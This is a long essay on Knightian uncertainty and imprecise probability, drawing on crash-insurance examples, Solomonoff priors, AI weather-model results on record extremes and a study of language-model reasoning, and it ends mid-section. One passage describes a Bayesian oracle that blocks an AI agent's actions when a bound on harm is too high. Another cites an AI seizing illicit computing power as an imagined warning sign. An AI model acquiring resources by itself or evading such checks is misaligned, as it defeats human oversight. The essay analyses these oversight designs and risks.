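The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if a person's prices for bets break the laws of probability, somebody can construct bets at those prices that guarantee her a loss. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if her prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

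The possibility of a loss is a weak reason to change one's beliefs. The investor can refuse to bet, and if she also sells at $60, she would make a certain $20 from a bookmaker who bought both tickets from her. But Ramsey and de Finetti saw the loss as a sign of inconsistency, and the investor is inconsistent here because she values a certain $100 at $120.

The Dutch book argument doesn't count against credal sets, because it assumes that a person has one price at which she will both buy and sell a bet. Walley's conditions on separate buying and selling prices also rule out a sure loss. The argument shows that prices should be consistent, but not that each belief needs a single probability.

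Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, looked for a fault that does come from using intervals. His example is the pair of coin bets that a careless maximin chooser refuses, even though together they guarantee $5. Someone with a single probability of heads accepts the first bet if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. Elga claims that every perfectly rational person who knows both bets are coming will also accept at least one.

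Elga then asks what rule could make a person with an interval of 10–80% behave this way. A rule that leaves each bet optional also allows her to refuse both. A stricter rule might require her to use the midpoint, but then she must value a $100 ticket on heads at exactly $45, the kind of precision she was trying to avoid. She might instead narrow her interval to fit what she has just done. Elga objects that someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain.

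The remaining possibility is that she commits herself to accepting the second bet when she refuses the first. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally considers the second bet, its consequences are the same whether or not she refused an earlier bet, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one case but not the other.

Several philosophers have replied to Elga's argument. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended maximin, which Elga exempted from his criticism in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argued that his assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argued that the same reasoning would show that any two goods are comparable, which seems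 too strong a result to derive from a pair of bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's conclusion by treating an imprecise belief as a case of vagueness.

A program that compares whole plans avoids Sally's difficulty. Accepting both bets beats refusing both by $5 under every distribution, so even maximality eliminates refusing both. The program can then carry out the plan it selected. The difficulty returns only if the program chooses afresh at each step, as the maximin chooser did when she abandoned her plan with Ellsberg's urn.

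### Maximin as a strange prior

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised maximin in one of his 2014 posts titled *Knightian uncertainty*. He argued that the rule is no counterexample to Bayesianism, because a Bayesian with a suitable prior can behave in the same way. One of his imaginary Bayesians, Paranoid Perry, assumes that anything ambiguous will turn out badly for him. Perry can match maximin on both buying and selling crash insurance with one distribution, because he thinks a crash is more likely if he sells the insurance than if he buys it.

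In a later post, *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares rejected maximin for the same reason that Perry seems irrational. Whether the stock market crashes doesn't depend on who has sold insurance. Soares also thought part of the rule's appeal comes from a dislike of betting. Refusing bets that other people offer is a decent habit, but to a Bayesian every choice, including the choice to abstain, is a bet on which available action is best.

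This is a good objection to anyone who defends maximin as a description of how the world behaves, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's chooser need not believe that nature is hostile. She may just want a guarantee that holds for every distribution she can't rule out. Perry's suspicion is also sometimes justified, for instance when the buyers of crash insurance know more than the seller, or when a computer program faces an attacker who will look for its weakest point.

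### One number for the crash

Suppose the insurance seller replaces her range of 0 to 5% with its midpoint, *p* = 2.5%. Selling unhedged then has an expected loss of about $0.57 million, and selling hedged has an expected profit of about $0.27 million, so she hedges, as she would under maximin.

| Probability of a crash | Sell unhedged | Sell hedged | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.37 | Sell unhedged |
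| 2.5% | −0.57 | 0.27 | Sell hedged |
| 10% | −4.37 | −0.14 | Abstain |

Within her original range, the Bayesian chooses differently from maximin only if her *p* is below about 0.66%, or one in 151. She would then gain little by being right. If the true probability is 0.5%, selling unhedged is worth 0.07 million a year more than hedging, but if it is 2.5%, selling unhedged is worth 0.83 million a year less.

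An annual crash probability below one in 151, or about 0.66%, would take a long record to justify. Under Laplace's rule of succession, it would take 150 years without a crash, or more than 300 years if the record contained one crash. With one crash, the Dow's roughly 130 years give about 1.5%. For 95% confidence that the annual rate is below 0.66%, the record would need to span about 450 years without a crash.

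Knowledge of how markets work could justify a low figure sooner. American exchanges now stop trading for the rest of the day once the S&P 500 has fallen by 20%, which is a reason to think another one-day fall of that size is unlikely. But prices can still fall further the next morning, so the rule is a much weaker reason to think a crash spread over a week is unlikely.

A Bayesian with no such evidence may try to spread her belief evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how she describes them. An even spread over a quantity is an uneven spread over its reciprocal, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jake Chandler. Suppose she will say only that crashes occur at a rate between 0.1% and 5% a year, which is equivalent to once every 20 to 1,000 years on average. If she spreads her belief evenly over the rate, her probability of a crash next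 year is 2.55% and she hedges. If she spreads it evenly over the number of years between crashes, her probability is 0.40% and she sells unhedged.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives a similar example from a debate about AI. Suppose humanity has four safeguards against destruction by AI, and each has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The probability of disaster is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. One safeguard is oversight, which might or might not depend on aligned AI systems. If it does, it is useless once alignment has failed. If it doesn't, it still has an even chance of failing. If Grossi treats these two cases as equally likely, oversight fails three times out of four, and the probability of disaster rises to 9.375% although nobody has observed anything new.

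### Allowing for a flawed argument

A modeller can also put her doubts about a model into the probability itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster *X*, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If *A* means that it is sound, then

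P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the probability of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the published figure.

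The formula shows why nobody should believe that the 1987 crash had a probability of 10⁻⁸⁹. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that share prices follow the normal distribution, under which a crash is practically impossible. Her overall probability of a crash is then a tenth of the probability she gives it if the normal distribution is wrong. If she puts that conditional probability at 2% a year, her overall probability is 0.2% and she sells unhedged, but if she puts it at 20%, her overall probability is 2% and she hedges.

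She may be able to estimate P(not *A*) from how often similar arguments have failed. Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, similarly suggests judging a model by its successful predictions and by how long people have thought about it. Neither method helps with P(*X* given not *A*). "Not *A*" covers every alternative to her theory, including ones nobody has thought of, and Grossi argues that no one can calibrate a catch-all like this. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that when a model fails, its user falls back on whatever she believed without it, so doubts about a pessimistic model are reassuring only if that belief was more optimistic.

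Ord and colleagues' formula has the same structure as Huber's contamination model, with P(not *A*) in place of ε. Both allow for the possibility that the modeller's theory is wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula gives a single number because the modeller has to guess one distribution for the case where the argument fails, whereas Huber's model gives a range because it doesn't require that guess.

### A probability over probabilities

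A single distribution can represent how much evidence supports a probability. Suppose one modeller has 38 years of records with no crashes and another has 998 years of records with 24 crashes. Under Laplace's rule, both put the probability of a crash next year at 2.5%. If a crash then happens, the first modeller's figure rises to 4.9% and the second's to only 2.6%. Each has a distribution over possible crash rates, and the second modeller's figure moves less because that distribution is much narrower. Philosophers who follow Brian Skyrms call this stability "resilience".

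For a single choice by expected utility, however, only the average of the distribution matters, so both modellers would make the same decision about next year's insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore notes that although resilience captures the difference in evidence, it can't explain why people prefer the known chances in Ellsberg's urn.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that can. Their smooth ambiguity model gives an option *f* the value

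*V*(*f*) = ∫ φ(E_P(*f*)) dμ(P)

where μ is a distribution over the possible distributions P, and E_P is the expected utility under each. The function φ is a curve that flattens as it rises, so an option loses value when its expectation varies widely from one P to another. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the rule comes to maximin.

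Suppose φ is the square root, winning has a utility of 1, and every chance of drawing black from 0 to 2/3 is equally likely. A bet on black is as good as a bet with a known chance of 29.6%, which is worse than the known 1/3 for red. A bet on red or yellow is as good as a bet with a known chance of 65.2%, which is worse than the known 2/3 for black or yellow. The rule therefore produces both usual choices with a single μ.

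It can also make the insurance seller more careful. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the crash rate is 5% and a 90% chance that it is 0. Her average crash rate is 0.5%, so an ordinary Bayesian would sell unhedged. With φ(*x*) = −e^(−*x*), selling unhedged is as good to her as a certain loss of 0.07 million and hedging is as good as a certain gain of 0.37 million, so she hedges.

Under maximin, a possibility can determine the choice once it is admitted, however remote it is. The smooth model avoids this by giving remote possibilities only a little weight. But the modeller still has to specify μ and choose φ. If she can't justify a single probability for a crash, she may find it no easier to justify μ, which is a whole distribution over such probabilities.

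### A prior over all computable worlds

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every world a computer could simulate. It gives each program that generates predictions a weight of about 2^(−*n*), where *n* is its length in bits. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If the true world is computable, the prior includes it, so realizability holds even if nobody has thought of the right theory.

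If the shortest program for the true world has *K* bits, the total error of a learner using this prior exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most *K* bits, however long the learner goes on predicting. Error here is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This guarantee is strong over an unlimited future but less reassuring about crashes. If *K* is 1,000, the learner could still underestimate the probability of a crash by a factor of 1,000 before each of 100 crashes and stay within the bound.

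No program can compute the prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output. A practical version has to leave out long or slow programs, which may include the one that describes the true world. Even the full prior leaves out the learner itself, because the learner's predictions aren't computable.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, uses this to argue that a universal prior can't settle the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose programs for dangerous worlds are ten bits shorter than programs for safe worlds in one language and ten bits longer in another. The prior odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a dangerous world in the first language and 1,000 to 1 against it in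 the second. If a catastrophe has a probability of 90% in the dangerous worlds and 1% in the safe ones, its overall probability is about 90% in the first language and 1% in the second.

The essay argues that the many moderate theories won't keep the average steady if a change of language makes a whole group of theories shorter at once. It also grants that the disagreement between two languages is limited by the length of the program that translates one into the other. Evidence can quickly overcome a gap of ten bits when the theories predict different things, so the argument depends on theories that have so far made the same predictions.

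### A cautious bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a design that keeps the Bayesian prior but adds some of the caution of worst-case analysis. Before an AI agent acts, a separate system estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Unlike Dalrymple's gatekeeper, this system doesn't need a proof about the whole policy in advance.

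The simplest version multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by the probability of harm under it. It then takes the hypothesis with the largest product and reports that hypothesis's probability of harm.

| Hypothesis | Its probability | Probability of harm under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Intermediate | 9.9% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

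An ordinary Bayesian would add up the products and report a 0.34% probability of harm. A credal set containing all three hypotheses would give an upper probability of 50%. The cautious rule selects the intermediate hypothesis, which gives a probability of 2%.

The rule works because, with enough independent data, the true hypothesis becomes the most probable one. The selected hypothesis is then no more probable than the true one, but the product of its probability and the probability of harm under it is at least as large. The probability of harm under the selected hypothesis must therefore be at least as high as under the true one.

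For data that aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues use a different property of Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Suppose it started with at least 10% and δ is 1%. A checker that considers every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.1%, and uses the worst, will then include the true hypothesis at all times with 99% confidence. In the table, the checker still considers the dangerous hypothesis, so the bound is 50%.

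This second version is close to a credal set restricted to members that have predicted the data well enough. It offers a principled way to discard implausible theories, which Kolly and Segerie's unweighted collection lacks. But somebody has to supply the prior, and the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis isn't on the list. A dangerous hypothesis about crashes may also keep a moderate probability for decades because there are so few crashes to test it against.

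### Can forecasters supply the number?

Skilled people might still be able to estimate the probability of a rare event when no formula determines it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its best members, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than other participants, but most of the questions had answers within a year, and few concerned extreme events.

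In a joint 2013 paper, Taleb and Tetlock agreed that predicting whether something will happen differs from managing what one stands to lose. Taleb and other colleagues later argued that we can infer little about fat-tailed losses from skill at yes-or-no questions, because the size of such an event matters more than whether it crosses a threshold. Tetlock and his colleagues called this a false dichotomy, since people can improve their probability estimates and prepare for systemic risks at the same time.

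The insurance example partly supports both sides. Suppose the true probability of a crash is 2.5% and a forecaster says 0.5%. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. On average, her score would be only 0.02², or 0.0004, worse than that of someone who forecast 2.5%, which would barely affect her ranking. But anyone who relied on her forecast to sell unhedged insurance would lose an average of 0.57 million a year. This supports Taleb's warning that a good score can hide a ruinous mistake.

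However, a seller who hedges has capped her loss at 5 million, so the probability of a yes-or-no event is all she needs. She only has to know whether it is below 7.4%, and a careful forecaster may well be able to tell her. It is much harder to find out whether a forecaster can distinguish 0.5% from 2.5%. A hundred independent questions would begin to show it, but at one question a year about stock market crashes, that would take a century.

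In a 2022 tournament on existential risks that Tetlock helped to organise, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median subject expert put it at 6%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Able people with access to the same evidence can therefore differ by a factor of six, though we can't tell from this result which group was right.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework reaches roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid striking the Earth is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the probability that AI will destroy humanity is not canonical, because optimistic and pessimistic theories both fit events so far. If those events are equally likely under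 both theories, Bayes' rule leaves the theories' relative odds unchanged.

New evidence may not bring the two sides closer together if they interpret it differently. Suppose an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. A pessimist may conclude that AI systems are advancing faster than people can control them, while an optimist may expect the warning to lead to regulation, so their estimates move further apart.

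A reader objected that aliens who saw a moon-sized meteor approaching their planet could predict the result even if no meteor had ever hit it. The essay's author agreed, but replied that the aliens would understand the mechanism, whereas people disagree about the mechanism for AI. Whether the mechanism is understood is a better criterion than whether the event has happened before. It also limits the argument, because it leaves open how much people could use existing evidence about AI systems to decide between the rival mechanisms.

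The essay goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the original disagreement intact. A theory that predicts a 5% risk of catastrophe every year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so such a record would refute it. The claim holds only for theories in which the danger has not started yet.

It suggests that rivals agree in advance on an observable event that would precede the catastrophe, and on which way that event should move their estimates. One example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power by itself. Stock market analysts are better placed because they can already compare their theories with one crash like that of 1987 and many smaller falls. That evidence makes a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ or 50% for such a crash indefensible, but it doesn't determine whether the figure is nearer 0.5% or 2.5%.

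## How do learned and AI-written models handle unprecedented events?

Weather is better than stock market crashes for testing how well a model handles events unlike those in its training data. Crashes are too rare, while thousands of local weather records are broken every year. Researchers can also remove past storms from a model's training data to see how well it predicts storms that are new to it.

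A physics-based weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations of motion. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state a few hours ahead, and it repeats that step to forecast further ahead. Learned models now lead on most average scores. For instance, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat the main European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Extremes make up a tiny part of such averages, so a good average score is weak evidence that a model forecasts extremes well.

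### Storms deleted from the training data

A "gray swan" is a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such events artificially. They trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on different versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. They trained five networks on each version, using different random starting points, and ran each network from 51 slightly different initial states of the atmosphere.

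| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong tropical storms (Category 3–5) removed worldwide | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific or North Atlantic only | Much better in that ocean than with worldwide removal |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day, and its central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on complete data predicted a drop below 970, though about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm.

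The networks could represent a Category 5 storm, since pressure is just a number in their output. In this report's terms, the storm was in the state space, but the networks did not forecast it. Randomly deleting as much data did no harm, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The same networks also forecast ordinary weather and storm paths about as well as the other networks.

The networks' training data included equally low pressures outside the tropics, but temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical ones. What the networks learned carried over to another ocean when the mechanism was the same, but it did not carry over to storms with a different mechanism. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, networks trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on the complete data.

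Adding physical laws may not be enough to fix the forecasts. Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts broke the normal balance between pressure and wind within about 200 km of a storm's centre. But the networks trained on complete data also broke this balance and still forecast strong storms, so the missing balance can't fully explain why the other networks failed to.

Messori and colleagues report that two learned models forecast the rainfall from a 2024 storm in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the models' training data. Similar storms had occurred elsewhere, so transfer between regions probably explains this success too. A model of one country's stock market might likewise learn from crashes in another, provided that the same mechanism causes both.

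A storm can be unusual in its path as well as its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storm paths from 2020 to 2024. The learned model Pangu-Weather did better than physics-based models overall, but worse on rare paths with a sudden turn.

### Do learned models fail on records?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a much larger test without retraining anything. They divided the world's land into a grid and found each square's records for each calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Across all weather, most of the learned models had smaller errors than the European physics-based forecast, but on the record-breaking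 cases their errors were larger at almost every lead time. They also underestimated these cases by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

The pattern may also arise because the models in this test give one number per forecast and are trained to minimize average squared error. The forecast that minimizes this error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme.

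Suppose that daily temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a physics-based forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Multiplying every forecast departure from normal by 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, gives the smallest average error and reduces the typical error from 3 degrees to 2.4. But the adjusted forecast is on average 2.9 degrees too low on days that turn out 8 degrees above normal, and 4.3 degrees too low on days 12 degrees above normal. On those 12-degree days its typical error is 4.7 degrees, while the original forecast's is still 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to the departure from normal, even though the forecaster understands the weather.

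This example shows that growing underestimates don't prove learned models can't extrapolate, but it doesn't show that they can. A fairer test uses ensembles, which produce many possible futures and so give each event a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European physics-based ensemble over 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better.

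The result depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is used to score the forecasts. Two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles led clearly on the reconstruction used to fine-tune them and had no consistent lead on the other. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was 10% better at three days and 19% better at three and a half. This is good evidence about forecasts of record heat, although it covers only one year.

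In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) examined more extreme events. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% on a score for record heat. For heat at least two local standard deviations beyond the record, their lead grew to 55–62%. The results for wind were mixed, and one of the four was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

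The growing lead on heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned ensembles gained much of their advantage by raising fewer false alarms. When such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was about 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's.

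Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the user. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the economic value of forecasts in which the physics-based model was more useful when protection was cheap compared with the loss, and the learned model was more useful when protection was expensive. A seller of crash insurance who can hedge cheaply is in the first situation, because a missed crash costs her far more than a false alarm.

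Learned ensembles still predict a tropical storm's location better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that WeatherNext 2's underlying model, FGN, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error on them stayed below 10%.

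Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies and found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models. Their formal review excluded preprints, and almost all the tests on records in it used single-number forecasts, so it conflicts less with the newer results than it seems to. Combining the two kinds of model may be better than choosing between them. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, feeding Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a detailed physics-based model increased the lead time for useful warnings of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5 days.

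Given these results, it is hard to defend a general claim that learned models can't forecast local records. They don't overturn Sun and colleagues' finding, because a local record may resemble weather from another place in the training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that delete extreme events from the training data and retrain the model, which would show whether the model can extrapolate or relies on similar weather from elsewhere.

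### Would a set of predictions reveal an unfamiliar event?

Set-valued neural networks give each outcome a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. The hope is that a model that can't predict an unfamiliar storm might still show that the storm is unfamiliar. One simple method is to train several networks from different random starting points and keep all their predictions. If three networks give a Category 5 storm probabilities of 2%, 10% and 45%, the result is a range of 2–45%. Averaging them would give 19% and hide the disagreement.

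Hurricane Lee shows how this can fail. The five networks trained without strong storms had different starting points, yet none of their forecasts came close to the real storm, and an interval spanning all of them would have excluded it. The networks had the same gap in their training data, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that three learned models of different designs tended to make errors on the same records.

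Wider predictions catch more surprises but raise more false alarms. In Wessel and colleagues' test, 39–45% of heat records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble. A standard statistical correction, which shifts and rescales the ensemble to fit its past errors, reduced that share to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, whereas the original predicted only about two-thirds as many.

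The two learned ensembles missed 9–21% of records on the same data and overpredicted the number of records by at most a few per cent. At individual weather stations, however, 50–52% of the records exceeded every ensemble member's forecast. A safety check that treated an ensemble's range as the full range of possibilities would therefore miss many of the events it was meant to cover.

Weather ensembles give probabilities rather than credal sets, so these figures measure the downside of a wider range, not the performance of set-valued networks themselves. *Beyond Bayes-optimality: meta-learning what you know you don't know*, a 2022 paper, instead trains networks to respond to ambiguity itself, and presents its methods as a starting point.

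### World models written as programs

A language model can also write a world model as an ordinary computer program, which the ARIA programme hopes to do on a large scale. In one method, an agent records each situation, what it did and what happened next. The language model writes a function that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action, and a computer runs that function on every record. When a prediction is wrong, the language model receives the program and the failed case, and rewrites the program. The computer accepts the new version only if it also reproduces all the earlier records.

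Suppose a warehouse robot's program has a rule that pushing a box moves it one square. The robot pushes a box against a wall, and the box does not move. The language model then adds a condition that the next square must be empty. This revision covers every wall in the warehouse, including those the robot has never visited. A general rule can therefore let a program make predictions about situations well outside its data, as the equations of motion do for a physics-based weather model.

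A general rule can also be wrong. A program in which a spring's force is proportional to its extension will fit any number of gentle pulls. It will then predict an enormous force for a pull that would snap the spring, and the loop will correct this error only after the spring has broken.

Rare events make the problem worse. After 38 years without a crash, a market program with only calm years and ordinary falls reproduces every record, and so does one with an added branch for a crash. Testing against those records can't show which is right, and a rule that prefers shorter programs would discard the crash branch. Keeping both programs and planning for the worse one amounts to using a credal set, but this requires the language model to have written the crash branch. It may well do so for a stock market, because it has learned from many texts about past crashes, but there are no such texts for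 a mechanism that nobody has described.

### Can language models recognise a question without a settled probability?

Language models that write world models should be able to tell a well-supported probability from a guess. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) studied the related question of whether longer reasoning helps when the reasoner can't tell how reliable its own evidence is. His benchmark, FEH-79, has 79 questions on one-off forecasts, newly invented situations, open-ended dilemmas and strategic conflicts. It also has 50 control items, such as questions with definite answers.

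Bogdan's theory predicts that longer reasoning will hurt performance on the uncertain questions. Each new consideration adds some information but also commits the reasoner more firmly to a view of how reliable the evidence is. If that reliability is uncertain enough, the best policy is to stop after a few strong considerations. Under further conditions, this policy is the same as take-the-best, a simple rule that chooses between options using only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them.

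One study tested seven language models on 45 items, with five lengths of reasoning and five repetitions of each, for 7,875 answers in all. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of 7.7 to 25.5, but did not lower it on the controls. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger open models. The results for the two frontier systems were in the same direction, but the effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

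Bogdan registered the prediction before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible. But accuracy is an awkward measure for some of these questions. One of his examples is how a hospital should choose between two patients who need the same ventilator. Any score depends on a prior view of what a good answer is, and a long answer that weighs both sides may lose marks for hesitating when hesitation is reasonable.

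A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that a language model can detect what kind of question it has been given. Bogdan's other measure comes closer to showing this. It combines how much the answers change with the wording, how much they change when the question is repeated, and how far the model's confidence departs from its accuracy. A program could compute the first two before anyone knows the outcome. If ten wordings of a question about next year's crash produced probabilities from 1% to 20%, the program could keep the range and mark any single probability as unsupported.

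In simulations where Bogdan set the degree of doubt, the score recovered it with a correlation above 0.96. This shows the calculation works, but not that variation in real language models' answers reflects doubt. A model might answer 2% every time because its training texts repeat that figure. As with the five storm networks, consistency is weak evidence when every answer has the same source. Bogdan also says his theory covers only one measurable kind of Knightian uncertainty.

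### Does machine learning neglect Knightian uncertainty?

Lehman and colleagues argued in 2025 that the basic assumptions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, exclude Knightian uncertainty. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) endorses their argument. The usual framework, the Markov decision process, assumes a complete list of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, even if the learner doesn't know those probabilities at first. Lehman and colleagues argue that living things cope with the unforeseen because open-ended evolution keeps producing new forms, including some that suit conditions nobody could have specified.

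The claim is right about the standard framework, but researchers have relaxed both assumptions. The interval models that a safety checker can use do not assume fixed probabilities. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) removes this assumption for continuous control, using Peng's theory of uncertain volatility.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the agent has a complete list of states. Its agent learns in a decision process with "growing awareness", and its regret bound is competitive with those of methods that never face an unknown unknown. The mathematics of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require researchers to ignore Knightian uncertainty.

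The charge is more convincing as a description of common practice. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) observes that research on game-playing programs has mostly dealt with randomness in the rules and with ignorance that enough practice removes. Training a weather model to minimise its average error also gives rare events little weight. Sun and colleagues' networks gave no signal that Hurricane Lee was unlike their training data. But the Dubai rainfall and the record heat of 2022 show that ordinary training can produce useful forecasts of locally unprecedented events when the data contain something similar.

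None of these experiments tests whether open-ended evolution would do better. Evolution also handles shocks through losses that a single decision-maker may be unable to bear. A species can survive a new disease because a few individuals happen to resist it while most die. An insurance firm facing a crash has only one balance sheet, and it gains nothing if a competitor survives because it happened to hedge.

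## Why do unknown unknowns escape the framework, and what can be done about them?

An insurance firm that has hedged still depends on somebody else to pay. The investor in the earlier example bought her hedge from a dealer. Her model has three states (a calm year, an ordinary fall and a crash), and the dealer pays what he owes in all of them. If a crash also ruins the dealer, she owes the full 50 million dollars and has lost the 0.3 million she paid for the hedge.

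Under her model, with a 5% limit on the probability *p* of a crash, her average gain was at least 0.13 million. If the dealer is sure to fail in a crash, her expectation is really 0.4 − 50.7*p*, which is a loss of 2.1 million when *p* is 5%. She would have done slightly better without the hedge. Her arithmetic was correct, but her model wrongly assumed that hedges always pay.

### An event without an interval

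Every distribution in a credal set gives probabilities only to the states on one fixed list and to groups of those states. "The dealer defaults" is neither a state nor a group of states in the investor's model, so no distribution in her set gives it a probability, and it therefore has no lower or upper probability. It doesn't even have the interval from 0 to 1, which would have marked it as an open question.

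Widening the credal set doesn't help. Even in the vacuous model, every distribution gives "calm, fall or crash" a probability of exactly 1. A modeller who uses the vacuous model still treats her list as complete and her payoffs as correct.

Someone with a richer model can easily describe the omission. An auditor might split the investor's single crash state into two, one in which the dealer pays and one in which he doesn't. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a family of economic models that work this way, with a hierarchy of state spaces and a map from each richer space to the poorer ones. A person with a poorer space has no conception of some events in the richer ones. The auditor's list of states may also have gaps, which only a still richer model would reveal.

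Once somebody names the default, it becomes a known unknown and the usual methods apply. If the dealer fails with probability *d* in a crash, the average loss in a crash is 5 + 45.3*d* million. Hedging has a positive lower expectation only if this loss is below 7.6 million, which requires *d* to be below about 5.7%. If the investor can't justify any limit on *d*, she abstains under maximin. That may be too cautious, but at least she knows what to investigate.

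A state space large enough to contain everything observable can include a default that the investor has not thought of, but it does not make her think of it. Suppose the states are all possible records of prices and payments, so that any default that leaves a trace is some group of records. The investor still has to say what each record costs her, and she may value a record that contains a default as if it were an ordinary crash. She also has to say which probability distributions over records are possible. If she assumes that the hedge pays whenever the market crashes, every record with a default has probability zero. If she assumes nothing, almost every event has a probability interval from 0 to 1.

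### A state called "anything else"

The obvious repair is to add a catch-all state for whatever the model has left out. Suppose the investor adds "anything else" with a probability of at most 1% and a loss of *x* million. The lower expectation of hedging becomes

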